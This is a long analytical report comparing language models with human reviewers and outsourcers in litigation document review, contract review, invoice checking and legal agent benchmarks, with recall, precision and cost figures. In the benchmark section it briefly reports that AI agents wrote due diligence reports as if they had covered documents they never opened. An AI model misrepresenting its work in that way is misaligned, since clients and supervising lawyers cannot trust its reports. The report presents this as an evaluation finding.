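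The reviewers missed more responsive documents than the software did. They read 34,409 documents in the software's order and left 10,595 unread. By Cormack and Grossman's calculation, the documents they read included 97.2% of those the expert considered responsive, or about 71 of the 73. The reviewers accepted 47 of these. The software's ranking therefore left about two responsive documents in the unread set, and the reviewers rejected about 24 that they had read. The elusion test was nearly right about the software's misses but didn't measure the reviewers' errors.

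This probably happens in many ordinary reviews. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, works for a litigation-services company and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on what defendants hand over. But he cites good evidence from a 2024 study by Grossman and four colleagues, which examined a real review of 169,000 documents. In five comparisons from that study, the estimate based on elusion was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than one that also sampled the documents people had read. In the worst case, it was 91% instead of 55%.

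A low elusion rate can also sound better than it is. In the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, Ahmadia and colleagues point out that a rate of 3% can be consistent with a recall of 55%, 75% or 95%, depending on how many responsive documents there are and how the review divided them. In the opioid sample, about 3% of the documents the team left out were responsive, and these made up more than a third of all the responsive documents. A client who believes that past human reviews found nearly everything may be relying on elusion tests, and comparing the new software with a standard that people never reached.

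### Did the model correct the expert or persuade him?

After the blind reading, the expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive but the tool had flagged. This time he could see the tool's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline, according to *Gen AI TAR*, a critique by Cameron, the lead analyst of the trade publication Legal IT Insider.

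If the ten new labels are right, the expert missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents (12%) the first time. The tool's recall would rise slightly, from 64 of 73 to 74 of 83, and its precision would rise from 29% to 33%.

But the second look could only help the tool. The expert reconsidered documents because the tool had flagged them, so every change he made turned one of its false alarms into a success. Nobody gave him arguments against any of the 73 documents he had accepted. He also didn't separately recheck the documents that only the human team had flagged, though he might have changed his mind about some of them.

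Cameron worries that the expert changed his labels because he was persuaded, not because they were wrong, since people tend to check polished work less carefully. No second expert judged the ten changes, so the study can't rule this out. Still, the expert kept his original label on 135 of the 151 documents, which suggests he wasn't deferring to the machine. Cameron suggests repeating the exercise in both directions, with another expert deciding who was right.

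### The same documents, on the same task

In October 2026 Cormack and Grossman published a reanalysis of the data, which Redgrave had given them. Their main objection is that the two reviews were different tasks, because first-level reviewers filtered the managed review, which lowered its recall, while the language-model review was unfiltered.

Cormack and Grossman therefore scored both products both ways, again using the expert's labels:

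| Recall by the expert's standard | Language-model tool | Active-learning software |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reviewers have the final say (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software has the final say (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

The tool's advantage disappears in both rows. The first difference is only about three documents in a sample of 73, so it is best treated as a tie. For the tool to reach its 59.5%, people would have had to read only the roughly 10,000 documents it flagged, compared with 34,409 in the managed review.

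The 97.2% recall is less impressive than it looks, because to reach it the company would have to hand over every document the software showed the reviewers, including those they judged not responsive. These documents make up 76% of the collection, and only about one in eleven is responsive. Picking the same number at random would already give a recall of about 76%. Cormack and Grossman themselves write that using active learning this way would probably be disproportionate because of the cost of reading the documents.

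Their stronger evidence comes from S-CAL, their own method for training a classifier on a labelled sample. They trained it on 2,000 of the first-level reviewers' labels, excluded the expert's 1,000 documents from the training, and repeated the process 20 times. On average, S-CAL roughly matched the language-model tool at both of the tool's usable cut-offs. It could also continue down its ranking until it found every relevant document, which no setting of the tool did. S-CAL agreed with the expert more closely than did the reviewers whose labels trained it, perhaps because a classifier smooths out some individual mistakes.

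Keeling and his co-authors had titled an article about their study *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*. The reanalysis refutes "better than TAR" as a general claim. The gap between 88% and 64% came largely from letting the reviewers overrule one product and not the other, so it doesn't show that language models beat older classifiers. Cameron had reached a similar view in June, when he wrote that an AI classifier had turned out to be better at TAR than one existing set-up, a narrower claim than the title's.

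But the reanalysis does not overturn two important results. A language model given a lawyer's prompt, and no training labels from this case, applied a difficult legal standard about as well as good classifiers that had such labels. And a 24-person team, working as it normally would, achieved 64% recall by the expert's standard. A client who hires an outsourcer gets the work of a team like this, including the relevant documents it wrongly rejects. Even if S-CAL is the better software, it needs people to label only 2,000 documents instead of reading 34,409, so for a company that sells first-level reading, the dispute is mostly about which software will replace it.

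Cormack and Grossman have a stake in S-CAL, but they are candid about the study's limits. The data come from one matter, one review team and one set of prompts. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. The results may not carry over to an obscure dispute, because the opioid litigation has received so much press and commentary. Redgrave also keeps its prompts confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

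The Redgrave team doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis. Before the reanalysis came out, a panel of specialists debated competing interpretations of what seems to be the same study. Jeremy Pickens, an expert at the ALSP Elevate, was on the panel. According to Elevate (2026), he argued that sampling and validation matter more for a defensible result than the choice of technology.

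### Earlier rounds of the argument

Lawyers had a similar debate about older classifiers. Much of the early evidence came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations of search methods. In its 2009 legal track, participants searched 569,034 emails. Cormack and Grossman report that the technology-assisted reviews ranged from 67% precision with 87% recall to 88% precision with 69% recall. In 2011 they used the TREC data to argue that technology-assisted review could be more effective than having people read every document. A federal judge drew on such studies when he approved the technology in 2012.

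The old figures are also relevant to the opioid test. Keeling attributes the tool's 29% precision partly to the rarity of responsive documents, which made up about 7% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman answer that responsive documents were much rarer in the TREC tasks, between 0.3% and 1.5%, and that precision was still at least 67%. That is a good reply to the argument about rarity, but the opioid task may still have been harder for another reason. Deciding whether someone recklessly disregarded a regulation may well be harder than finding emails about a topic.

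Keeling argued for the other side in 2020, when he and three co-authors published data that they said demonstrated that human review significantly improves a production. Grossman and Cormack (2021) alleged a material error and pointed to research in which human screening of a classifier's results raised precision but lowered recall. *Humans Against the Machines*, by Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, rejected the allegation. The opioid data fit what Grossman and Cormack said about screening, since the review in which people made the final decisions was more precise but found fewer relevant documents.

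Language models became a serious part of the debate in 2024. Omrani and colleagues reported 96% recall and 60% precision for GPT-4 in their live test, without tuning the system for that case. In the National Law Review that November, Grossman and her co-authors still asked whether anyone could show that such models worked as well as existing methods, and noted that no study had yet found them superior to the best technology-assisted review.

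### How often do people agree with each other?

All these figures depend on treating somebody's labels as correct. To check how reliable such labels are, researchers often have two people judge the same documents and measure their overlap. This is the number of documents that both labelled responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them did. If two reviewers each flag 100 documents and 50 are the same, they have flagged 150 different documents in total, so the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

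Suppose one of these reviewers is the expert and we measure the other against the expert's labels. The second reviewer found 50 of the expert's 100 documents, so recall is 50%. Half of the documents the second reviewer flagged are correct, so precision is also 50%. In general, if two people flag the same number of documents and their overlap is J, each has a recall and precision of 2J/(1 + J) when measured against the other's labels. If they flag different numbers, the formula gives the harmonic mean of recall and precision, often called F1.

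Cormack and Grossman collected overlap figures from the opioid study and from earlier research. The last column applies the formula to them:

| Whose labels | Overlap | Score of one against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers and two later teams, in a US Justice Department inquiry | 0.158 and 0.163 | 27% and 28% |
| Retired analysts | 0.295 and 0.350 | 46% and 52% |
| Opioid expert and first-level reviewers | 0.322 | 49% |
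| Opioid expert and S-CAL | 0.361 | 53% |
| Opioid expert and language-model tool, generous cut-off | 0.275 | 43% |
| Opioid expert and language-model tool, strict cut-off | 0.421 | 59% |
| One archivist, judging the same documents twice | 0.602 to 0.806 | 75% to 89% |

Overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. If we graded one reviewer by another's labels, we would conclude that the first got about half right at best. Some of this disagreement is carelessness. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues found in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that even experienced barristers on a large Irish case behaved in odd ways that could have distorted the results if nobody had noticed. But two careful lawyers can also reasonably label the same document differently.

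That makes the 88% and the 64% harder to interpret. The lawyer who wrote the opioid prompt may have read the rules more like the expert did, while the first-level reviewers may have applied a different but defensible reading thousands of times. With another expert, the gap might have been smaller or even reversed. The study had only one expert, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the technology.

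Disagreement also limits how high any software can score. The archivist, graded against his own earlier labels, would have scored between 75% and 89%. Software that reproduced one set of his labels perfectly would have scored no better against the other. If a vendor reports both recall and precision well above 90% on a difficult review, buyers should ask whether the person grading it had already seen the software's answers.

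One figure in the table is encouraging for language models. At the strict cut-off, which leaves out the marginal documents and errors, the tool agreed with the expert more closely than the first-level reviewers or S-CAL did. Its agreement figure is also higher than any of those for two groups of professionals. The result comes from a small sample and only one expert, so it doesn't prove that the tool is the best reviewer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are clearly worse than people at document review.

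### A second test, from a closed investigation

Keeling's other recent study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, written with Mangum and colleagues, tested the same product on 1,600 documents from a closed regulatory matter. The results were much better, with 84% recall and 85% precision when borderline documents were excluded. An early version of the paper gave the recall as 89%, but the authors lowered it for publication.

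Part of the difference is that 35% of these documents were responsive, compared with 7% in the opioid sample. The grading was also more favorable to the software. The two lawyers who produced the final labels had led the original review and worked from its protocol, which was also the basis for the software's prompt, so the software and its graders started from much the same definition of a responsive document. The lawyers were told not to defer to the software's predictions, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding the predictions from them. They also split the sample between them, so nobody measured how often they would have disagreed.

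Keeling and colleagues conclude that the tool found responsive documents about as well as the original reviewers and wrongly flagged fewer documents. But they report overall recall and precision only for the tool, so readers can't check how close the two were.

The results for issue coding, in which reviewers sort documents by topic, were more mixed. The tool and the original reviewers disagreed about at least one of ten issues on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The two lawyers sided entirely with the tool on 167 of these and entirely with the original reviewers on 126. They sided partly with each on the other 87.

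For three of the issues, the article contains enough detail to work out how the people did as well:

| | Tool's recall | Tool's precision | Reviewers' recall | Reviewers' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 (only documents from 2023) | 100% | 18% | 88% | 56% |
| Issue 3 | 89% | 64% | 83% | 67% |
| Issue 8 | 82% | 100% | 95% | 57% |

These percentages are calculated from the article's counts. The percentages printed in the article differ for two of the issues, and recall and precision for issue 3 seem to be swapped. The calculation assumes that the tool and the reviewers were right whenever they agreed, because the lawyers only checked disagreements.

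The tool did badly on issue 1 because it couldn't see the documents' dates. On issue 3, it performed about as well as the reviewers. On issue 8, every document it flagged was correctly flagged, compared with only 58 of the 101 the reviewers had flagged. The tool was less reliable at issue coding than at deciding responsiveness, and apparently the reviewers were too.

Three issues out of ten are a small selection, and the tool may have done worse on others. Issue 5 consisted mostly of spreadsheets and charts. The reviewers assigned 57 documents to it and the tool assigned 23, with 13 documents in both sets. Keeling and colleagues attribute the tool's low recall partly to the format, since the relevant information was easier to see in the original file than in the extracted text.

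### What the tests leave out

Independent tests are scarce. HaystackID's *GenAI Document Review Case Study* (2025) describes another experiment by a company that sells review services. Its system could handle only about 48,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, including the instructions and the answer, so the company removed the largest files before it began. The company estimated that each token takes three bytes and that the prompt takes a third of the space, which would put the limit at about 96 kilobytes of text.

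Keeling and colleagues also excluded files that were too long or too short. This is reasonable, because a law firm would have people review such files anyway. But the published accuracy therefore applies only to the documents the software could read, and a long board report may matter more to a case than a hundred short emails.

Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o, which the 1,600-document study used. They can process longer files and should follow complicated instructions better, so the results probably understate what current software can do with the same documents. But a new test might not show much of the improvement if it again uses one lawyer's labels as the answer key. Once software makes fewer mistakes than that lawyer, some of its correct answers will count as errors.

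## How well do models do contract review and other junior legal work?

Language models get most parts of a junior lawyer's assignment right, but seldom all of them. There is much less evidence on how they compare with outsourced reviewers in contract work than in litigation. Only one study, published in January 2024, has had outsourcers and models read the same contracts. The tests from 2026 use far stronger models and harder work, but don't include outsourcers.

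### Ten contracts

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) compared junior lawyers, LPO reviewers and six language models on ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software to corporate legal departments. The reviewers took the supplier's side in half of the contracts and the buyer's side in the rest. Using a description of each deal and a playbook, they had to decide whether the contract met each standard in the playbook and point to the wording that settled it. Senior lawyers did the same exercise, and the researchers treated their majority view as correct.

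| | Spotting issues (F-score) | Locating them (F-score) | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO reviewers | 0.874 | 0.770 | 201 | $36.85 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.860 | 0.667 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4, newer version | 0.871 | 0.686 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| GPT-4, older version | 0.820 | 0.740 | 2.1 | $1.24 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.708 | 0.452 | 0.7 | $0.03 |

The F-score, or F1, combines recall and precision. The outsourcers scored highest at both spotting issues and locating them. One version of GPT-4 practically tied with them at spotting issues and the other came close at locating them, but neither did both. Martin and colleagues dismiss the remaining 0.03 gap in locating issues as trivial and conclude that models match outsourcers in quality, but that conclusion combines the best results of two different models.

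The F-scores also don't separate missed issues from false alarms, a distinction that matters to clients. The newer GPT-4 missed 9% of the issues and the outsourcers missed 18%, but about 17% of the issues GPT-4 raised were false alarms, compared with 7% for the outsourcers. The language-model tool in the opioid test showed the same pattern.

The case for disruption therefore rests on speed and price. Dividing cost by time in the table gives hourly rates of about $11 for an LPO reviewer and $79 for a junior lawyer. Through labour arbitrage, the outsourcers cost half as much as the junior lawyers despite taking three and a half times as long. Even at $11 an hour, they cost far more than the 25 cents for a model.

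The headline numbers are somewhat inflated, though. Martin and colleagues get their 99.97% saving by comparing junior lawyers with two versions of Claude, which cost two cents a contract but were less accurate than the newer GPT-4 at spotting issues. Their claim that a model can work 276 times as fast as an outsourcer is based on PaLM 2, the worst of the six models at locating issues. The newer GPT-4 was 43 times as fast as the outsourcers and 99.3% cheaper.

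These figures leave out the cost of checking. At the senior lawyers' implied rate of $105 an hour, 21 minutes of checking per contract would cancel GPT-4's price advantage over an outsourcer, though a careful client would check the outsourcer's work too. Writing and testing the prompts also took 16 hours on average, which at the same rate would add about $170 to the cost of each of these ten contracts, or $1.70 each if there were a thousand. Martin and colleagues reply that briefing people takes about as long.

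The LPO reviewers scored exactly 1 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 for the senior lawyers and 0.77 for the junior lawyers. Independent reviewers would rarely agree on everything, especially on questions that divided the senior lawyers. The LPO reviewers may have conferred, or a team leader may have aligned their answers before submitting them. If so, the 0.874 is the score of a supervised team rather than of a typical reviewer, and the extra work might help explain the 201 minutes.

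Ten contracts of one type are far too few to rank models or reviewers by differences of 0.003 or 0.01. Still, the study is decent evidence that a general-purpose model in late 2023 performed in roughly the same range as paid reviewers on playbook checks, and models have improved a lot since. It didn't test the second half of a contract reviewer's job, rewriting the clauses that fail.

### Checking lawyers' bills

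In *Better Bill GPT*, Onit researchers Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest on lawyers' invoices, which companies also pay outside services to check. They used 50 invoices, some real and some invented, with 492 charges in total. The reviewers applied a client's billing rules, such as a ban on combining unrelated tasks in a single entry. A panel of nine experienced invoice reviewers decided the correct answers.

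The best of six models reached an F-score of 81% on individual invoice charges, and the worst reached 52%. The best human group, lawyers with at least five years' experience, reached 43%. In deciding whether to approve or dispute a whole invoice, the two best models were right 92% of the time and the experienced lawyers 72%. The lawyers took a little over three minutes per invoice, at a cost of about $4.27, while the models took between 4 and 21 seconds and cost at most 13 cents.

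These gaps are much larger than those in the contract study, but the comparison favored the models. The researchers refined the prompts over several rounds to improve the models' accuracy, and they don't mention using a separate set of invoices for this when describing their method. The human reviewers had one pass and couldn't revise their answers. They also weren't told about the lawsuit or deal behind each bill, which they would normally know about.

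Some of the apparent human errors were probably matters of judgment. The panel members mostly agreed on which charges to dispute but much less on why, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Whitehouse and colleagues also asked the reviewers whether they would dispute each invoice in practice, considering factors such as the relationship with the law firm. With that discretion, the reviewers' agreement with the panel rose from 72% to 78%, still well below that of the best models. The models outperformed people most clearly on invoice review, which is about the most rule-bound kind of legal work.

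### Trials with law students

Both Onit studies compared people with models. Randomised trials measure how much AI helps people do the work, by comparing those randomly assigned to use it with those assigned to work without it. Nearly all participants in these trials so far have been law students.

In the first such trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz graded the students' work without knowing who had used GPT-4. The model made the students much faster at every kind of task, but it improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

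In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The 127 participants, from the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, did six assignments, some with one of the tools and some without. The two schools and two law firms paid for the study, and OpenAI and vLex provided free access.

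LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the detailed results from the working paper:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Better quality, on four of the six | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Hallucinations in the students' work | 11 | 3 |

A hallucination is something the model made up, such as a court case that doesn't exist. The gains in quality came mostly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except for o1-preview on a task about a single document that the students had in front of them. That result is encouraging for document work.

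The trial's only contract task was drafting a non-disclosure agreement, and neither tool improved the quality of the work. One task is too few to support a firm conclusion, but the best-known trial in the field provides no evidence that AI improves contract work.

Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130% in the published version. Gains above 100% must include improvements in quality as well as speed, because a student who finishes 37% sooner produces only 59% more per hour. For a company that bills by the hour, the relevant figure is the time saved, which ranges from about an eighth to a little over a third.

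In a newer trial, four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, tested about 100 students with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the tasks. The students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a rule from five legal sources, and half could use Gemini. They all later wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's problem, and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini.

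According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students with AI did 50% to 70% better on the first memo and finished it faster. They also did better on the second memo, when nobody had AI. The final revision often improved weak drafts but made some strong ones worse. A firm that has a model revise every final draft may therefore bring its best work closer to the average.

Software can help with legal work without writing anything. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Highlighting passages with software cut the time for a task by 30%. Document reviewers get similar help when software quotes the sentences behind its label for a document.

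Three of these four experiments share an author, and all four tested students on short exercises rather than contract attorneys on projects that last weeks. They also used old models, but that probably doesn't fully explain the contrast with the Onit studies. AI saves perhaps a quarter of the time when a person still reads the material, decides what to say and takes responsibility for it. Researchers found savings of 99% only when they left that person out.

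### Whole assignments

In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a test that bears directly on how often a client could leave the person out. Each task consists of an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to hand in, much as a partner would assign it to an associate (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). The model works as an agent that opens files, searches them and writes the result.

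One task is the kind of due diligence that outsourcers sell. The agent receives the contracts of a company that is about to be sold and must report every clause the sale could trigger. Other models grade the report against 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, and the agent passes only if it meets all 57. Harvey defends this strict standard by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete" (quoted in ClawdBytes, 2026).

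*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best system passed about 7% of the tasks on this test in May and 25% in October. The May figure comes from Harvey's own first results and the October figure from the testing company Vals AI, so differences in set-up may account for part of the rise.

Zhang and colleagues also mention that a model met about 83% of the individual criteria, but that figure shouldn't be compared with the 25% because it comes from an earlier run with a weaker model. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) tested several systems on the 1,251 public tasks in June. Their best off-the-shelf system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, met 82.8% of the criteria and passed 11.8% of the tasks.

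The newest results come from two separate tests on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first. Gemini took about 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task. Meta's Muse Ember scored within about two percentage points of it at 12 cents per task. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* ranks OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 first.

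| | Best system | Criteria met | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Liu, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 11.8% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, late 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |

The rows differ in tasks, graders and rules, so they don't show a trend. Vals AI warns that its November results aren't comparable even with its own earlier ones, partly because Harvey had since removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. A model fails a task if it misses even one criterion, so the earlier pass rates were probably too low.

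Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit for work with a serious hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. This changes the ranking considerably. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than Astra for Law did, but scored only 8.9% because it made an average of 1.68 serious false statements per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. Checking only that a report contains the required points doesn't reveal what the model invented, so a buyer who looks only at the share of criteria met could pick the wrong product.

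### Why 96% of the parts makes 27% of the tasks

The median task in Harvey's public set has 57 criteria. If a model meets each criterion with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it meets all 57 with probability p⁵⁷.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average number missed, out of 57 | Chance of meeting all 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 9.7 | 0.002% |
| 90% | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| 96.3% | 2.1 | 12% |
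| 99% | 0.6 | 56% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% |

If mistakes were independent, a model as good as Gemini 4 Argon would miss only about two criteria per task but still fail 88% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon actually failed 73%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since a model that misreads one contract may fail five criteria on that task and make no mistakes on the others. Some tasks are also easier or have fewer criteria. The same number of mistakes therefore leaves more tasks error-free, which explains how Claude Sonnet 4.6 could pass 11.8% of its tasks when it would have passed almost none if its mistakes were independent.

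Because the curve is so steep near the top, the pass rate can barely change for a long time and then rise very fast. Geng and Liu built a system of checklists and automatic checks around the same Claude model, which raised the share of criteria it met from 82.8% to 90.2% but the number of tasks it passed only from about 148 to 150 out of 1,251. Going from 96% to 99% of criteria would be a smaller step, but in the simple calculation it would more than quadruple the pass rate. So the current 27% is a poor guide to what models will do in a year or two.

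Most of the missing points aren't trivial. In Geng and Liu's analysis of another model, nearly two thirds of the failures were missing facts, wrong or missing numbers and dates, misapplied legal rules, defects in the document's form, or incomplete coverage. The agents sometimes wrote as if they had covered documents that they had never opened. This would worry anyone who relies on a due diligence report, because the report looks the same whether or not the agent opened the documents.

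Legal research shows a similar gap between points earned and answers fully right, with far fewer criteria per question. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 practising lawyers write 413 questions about American law, each with about nine criteria. The strongest of the thirteen models, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of the answers fully right. Across all the models, about 41% of the failures involved a criterion of the highest importance, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but at least one citation led to a bad link or the wrong source. All thirteen models came out before July, and Zhang and colleagues put the best score on this benchmark at 55% by October.

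The models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones, getting 20% of these fully right, compared with 30% of the others. A model graded the answers, but Drozdov and colleagues first compared its grading with that of three lawyers. It agreed with the lawyers' majority verdict on 87% of whole answers, about as often as the lawyers agreed among themselves. Some of the passes and failures are therefore probably grading mistakes.

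### Editing contracts

Playbook checks are easier than the other main part of contract review, marking up the other side's draft. Two benchmarks from 2026, ContractBench and RedlineBench, test this harder task. The company micro1 made the first with Ivo and the second with Crosby, both of which sell contract services. Another micro1 benchmark, LegalReasonBench, tests long assignments.

| | What the model does | Best score |
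|---|---|---|
| ContractBench, October 2026 | 350 contract reviews, compared with five lawyers' edits | 58% |
| RedlineBench, June 2026 | Negotiates software contracts over several rounds | 50% |
| LegalReasonBench, October 2026 | 122 assignments from 50 long legal matters | 51% |

These scores give partial credit, so their nearest equivalent on Harvey's test is the share of criteria met (96%), not the share of tasks passed (27%). They are much lower than 96%, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. On LegalReasonBench, no model completed a single matter in full. On ContractBench, the best model earned 69% of the points on commercial leases but only 57% on intellectual-property licences.

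Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, and Yang led the development of the three tests. They disclose this and point out that the independent benchmarks support the same conclusion. A company that makes tests has a reason to make hard ones, because a benchmark that every model has solved is of little use. Its partners gain if clients believe that contract work needs more than a general-purpose chatbot. None of this makes the scores wrong, but a score of 58% on a deliberately hard test doesn't mean that a model gets 42% of an ordinary contract wrong.

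Rankings also differ a lot between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best ContractBench scores on leases and marketing agreements, but ranked 28th or lower on Vals AI's version of Harvey's test, passing 9% of the tasks. A client that wants to replace an outsourcer's contract team would learn more by testing models on fifty of its own old contracts than from any of these leaderboards.

### Replacing a reviewer or helping one

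The 27% pass rate can't be compared directly with human performance, because Zhang and colleagues give no human scores for micro1's tests, and the leaderboards from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis list only models. The Onit study allows a rough guess at how people would do. Its junior lawyers found 84.5% of the issues and its outsourcers 82.3%. On a contract with ten issues, again assuming independent mistakes, a junior lawyer would find all ten 19% of the time and an outsourcer 14%. The newer GPT-4, with its recall of 91%, would find all ten 39% of the time, but with more false alarms. Junior lawyers and outsourcers would therefore also fail Harvey's standard most of the time, which is one reason law firms have a senior lawyer read their work.

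So the low pass rates show that somebody still has to check the result, not that models are worse than the people they might replace. Checking a long report is hard to do cheaply. A lawyer who receives a due diligence report with two of 57 points missing has to go back to the contracts to find out which two, and that is much of the work the client hoped to avoid. She still benefits from the 55 points already there, as the students benefited from their tools, but the client has replaced only the author of the first draft.

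Shorter tasks are easier to hand over to a model. At 96.3% accuracy per item, a model would complete a 12-item playbook without a mistake 64% of the time, compared with 12% for 57 items. Labeling a document as responsive or not in litigation is a single item. A litigation review that finds 80% of the responsive documents may well be good enough, but a buyer who hears about only 80% of the dangerous clauses could badly overpay. A company that sells first-level document review is therefore more exposed to today's models than one that sells finished due diligence reports or negotiates contracts.

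That advantage may not last even if models stop improving, because a client can split a report into smaller jobs. A model could search 400 contracts for one type of clause, then for the next, while a person checks samples and combines the answers. Outsourcers already divide the work among their staff in much the same way.

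## What does machine review cost, and what happens to the outsourcer's margin?

A language model can read a document for less than a dollar, and often for a few cents. The whole review costs much more because lawyers still have to write and test the prompt and read the documents the model flags. At plausible prices, a review like the opioid test would cost a client roughly a quarter to a half less with the model, even though lawyers in that test spent 98% fewer hours on the first reading. Most of the money the client saves would have gone to the company that supplied the readers.

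### The parts of the bill

Lawyers first spend some hours on setup, which means narrowing the collection and writing and revising the prompt. The software company charges for each document, directly or through a subscription. Lawyers then read a random sample to check the results, and more senior readers do a second-level review of whatever the software flagged. Setup and the sample cost about the same for 20,000 documents as for 200,000. The machine fee grows with the number of documents, and second-level review grows with the number flagged:

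flagged documents = set size × richness × recall ÷ precision

Multiplying the size of the document set by its richness gives the number of truly responsive documents. Multiplying that by recall gives the number the review found, and dividing the result by precision gives the total number it flagged, including false alarms.

In the opioid test, Cormack and Grossman estimated that 7.3% of the 45,004 documents were responsive. With 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, the language model would flag about 10,070 documents (45,004 × 7.3% × 87.7% ÷ 28.6%). The 24-person team, with 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision, would flag about 5,400 (45,004 × 7.3% × 64.4% ÷ 39.2%). Second-level readers would therefore get nearly twice as many documents from the model, and about 7,200 of the 10,070 wouldn't be responsive. The cost of the first reading doesn't include the time that second-level readers, who usually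 earn more, would spend on those documents.

The choice of cut-off has the same effect. In the 1,600-document test that Keeling and colleagues published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, including the borderline group required more than five readings for each extra responsive document found.

### What the 18 hours cover

Keeling reports that the opioid review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time with the language model. Cimplifi's team needed about 1,123 hours over seven business days. Both figures cover only the first reading and presumably leave out the time of the separate expert who read the 1,000 sampled documents. Cimplifi describes its work as a standard first-level review, and Cameron describes the 18 hours as one lawyer's time.

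It is less clear which documents the 1,123 hours cover. After reviewing 34,409 documents, the team read the other 10,595 so that the researchers had labels for the whole set. If the hours cover only the first group, the team read about 31 documents an hour. If they cover everything, it read 40 an hour, the usual human speed that Keeling gives in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. An ordinary review would have stopped before the last 10,595 documents, so if the hours include them, the comparison overstates the team's hours by about a quarter of the total.

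Adding second-level review changes the comparison more. At 50 documents an hour, reading the documents flagged by the model would take 201 hours, and reading those flagged by the team would take 108. The total would then be 219 hours with the model and 1,231 with the team, so the model would save 82% of the hours instead of 98%.

Ben Sexton of the review company JND gives a more detailed breakdown in a Conventus Law article about a commercial contract dispute, in which his team used the same Relativity tool on 197,010 documents. Some facts of the case were changed to protect the client.

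| Stage | Lawyers' hours | JND specialists' hours |
|---|---|---|
| First call and setup | 1.5 | 3 |
| Revising the prompts | 4 | 7 |
| Checking sample | 14 | 4 |
| Reporting the results | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 19.5 | 17.5 |

(Sexton prints 13.5 as the specialists' total, but the individual entries add up to 17.5.)

Nearly half of the 37 hours went into the checking sample, for which two lawyers read 1,000 documents. Revising the prompts took 13 rounds but needed only 206 documents. People reading the whole set at 50 documents an hour would have needed about 3,940 hours, so using the machine for the first reading took far less human time.

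But the table leaves out much of the work. The software flagged 32,172 documents, and checking all of them at the same speed would take 643 hours. Another 4,932 documents were too large or otherwise unsuitable for the tool, and reading those would take about 99 hours, well over twice the time in the table. Sexton's team also had to agree on the method with the other side, which the table doesn't count. That negotiation went smoothly, but Keeling and colleagues warn that some won't, and that an argument over disclosure and testing could make the new method more expensive than the old one.

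### From hours to dollars

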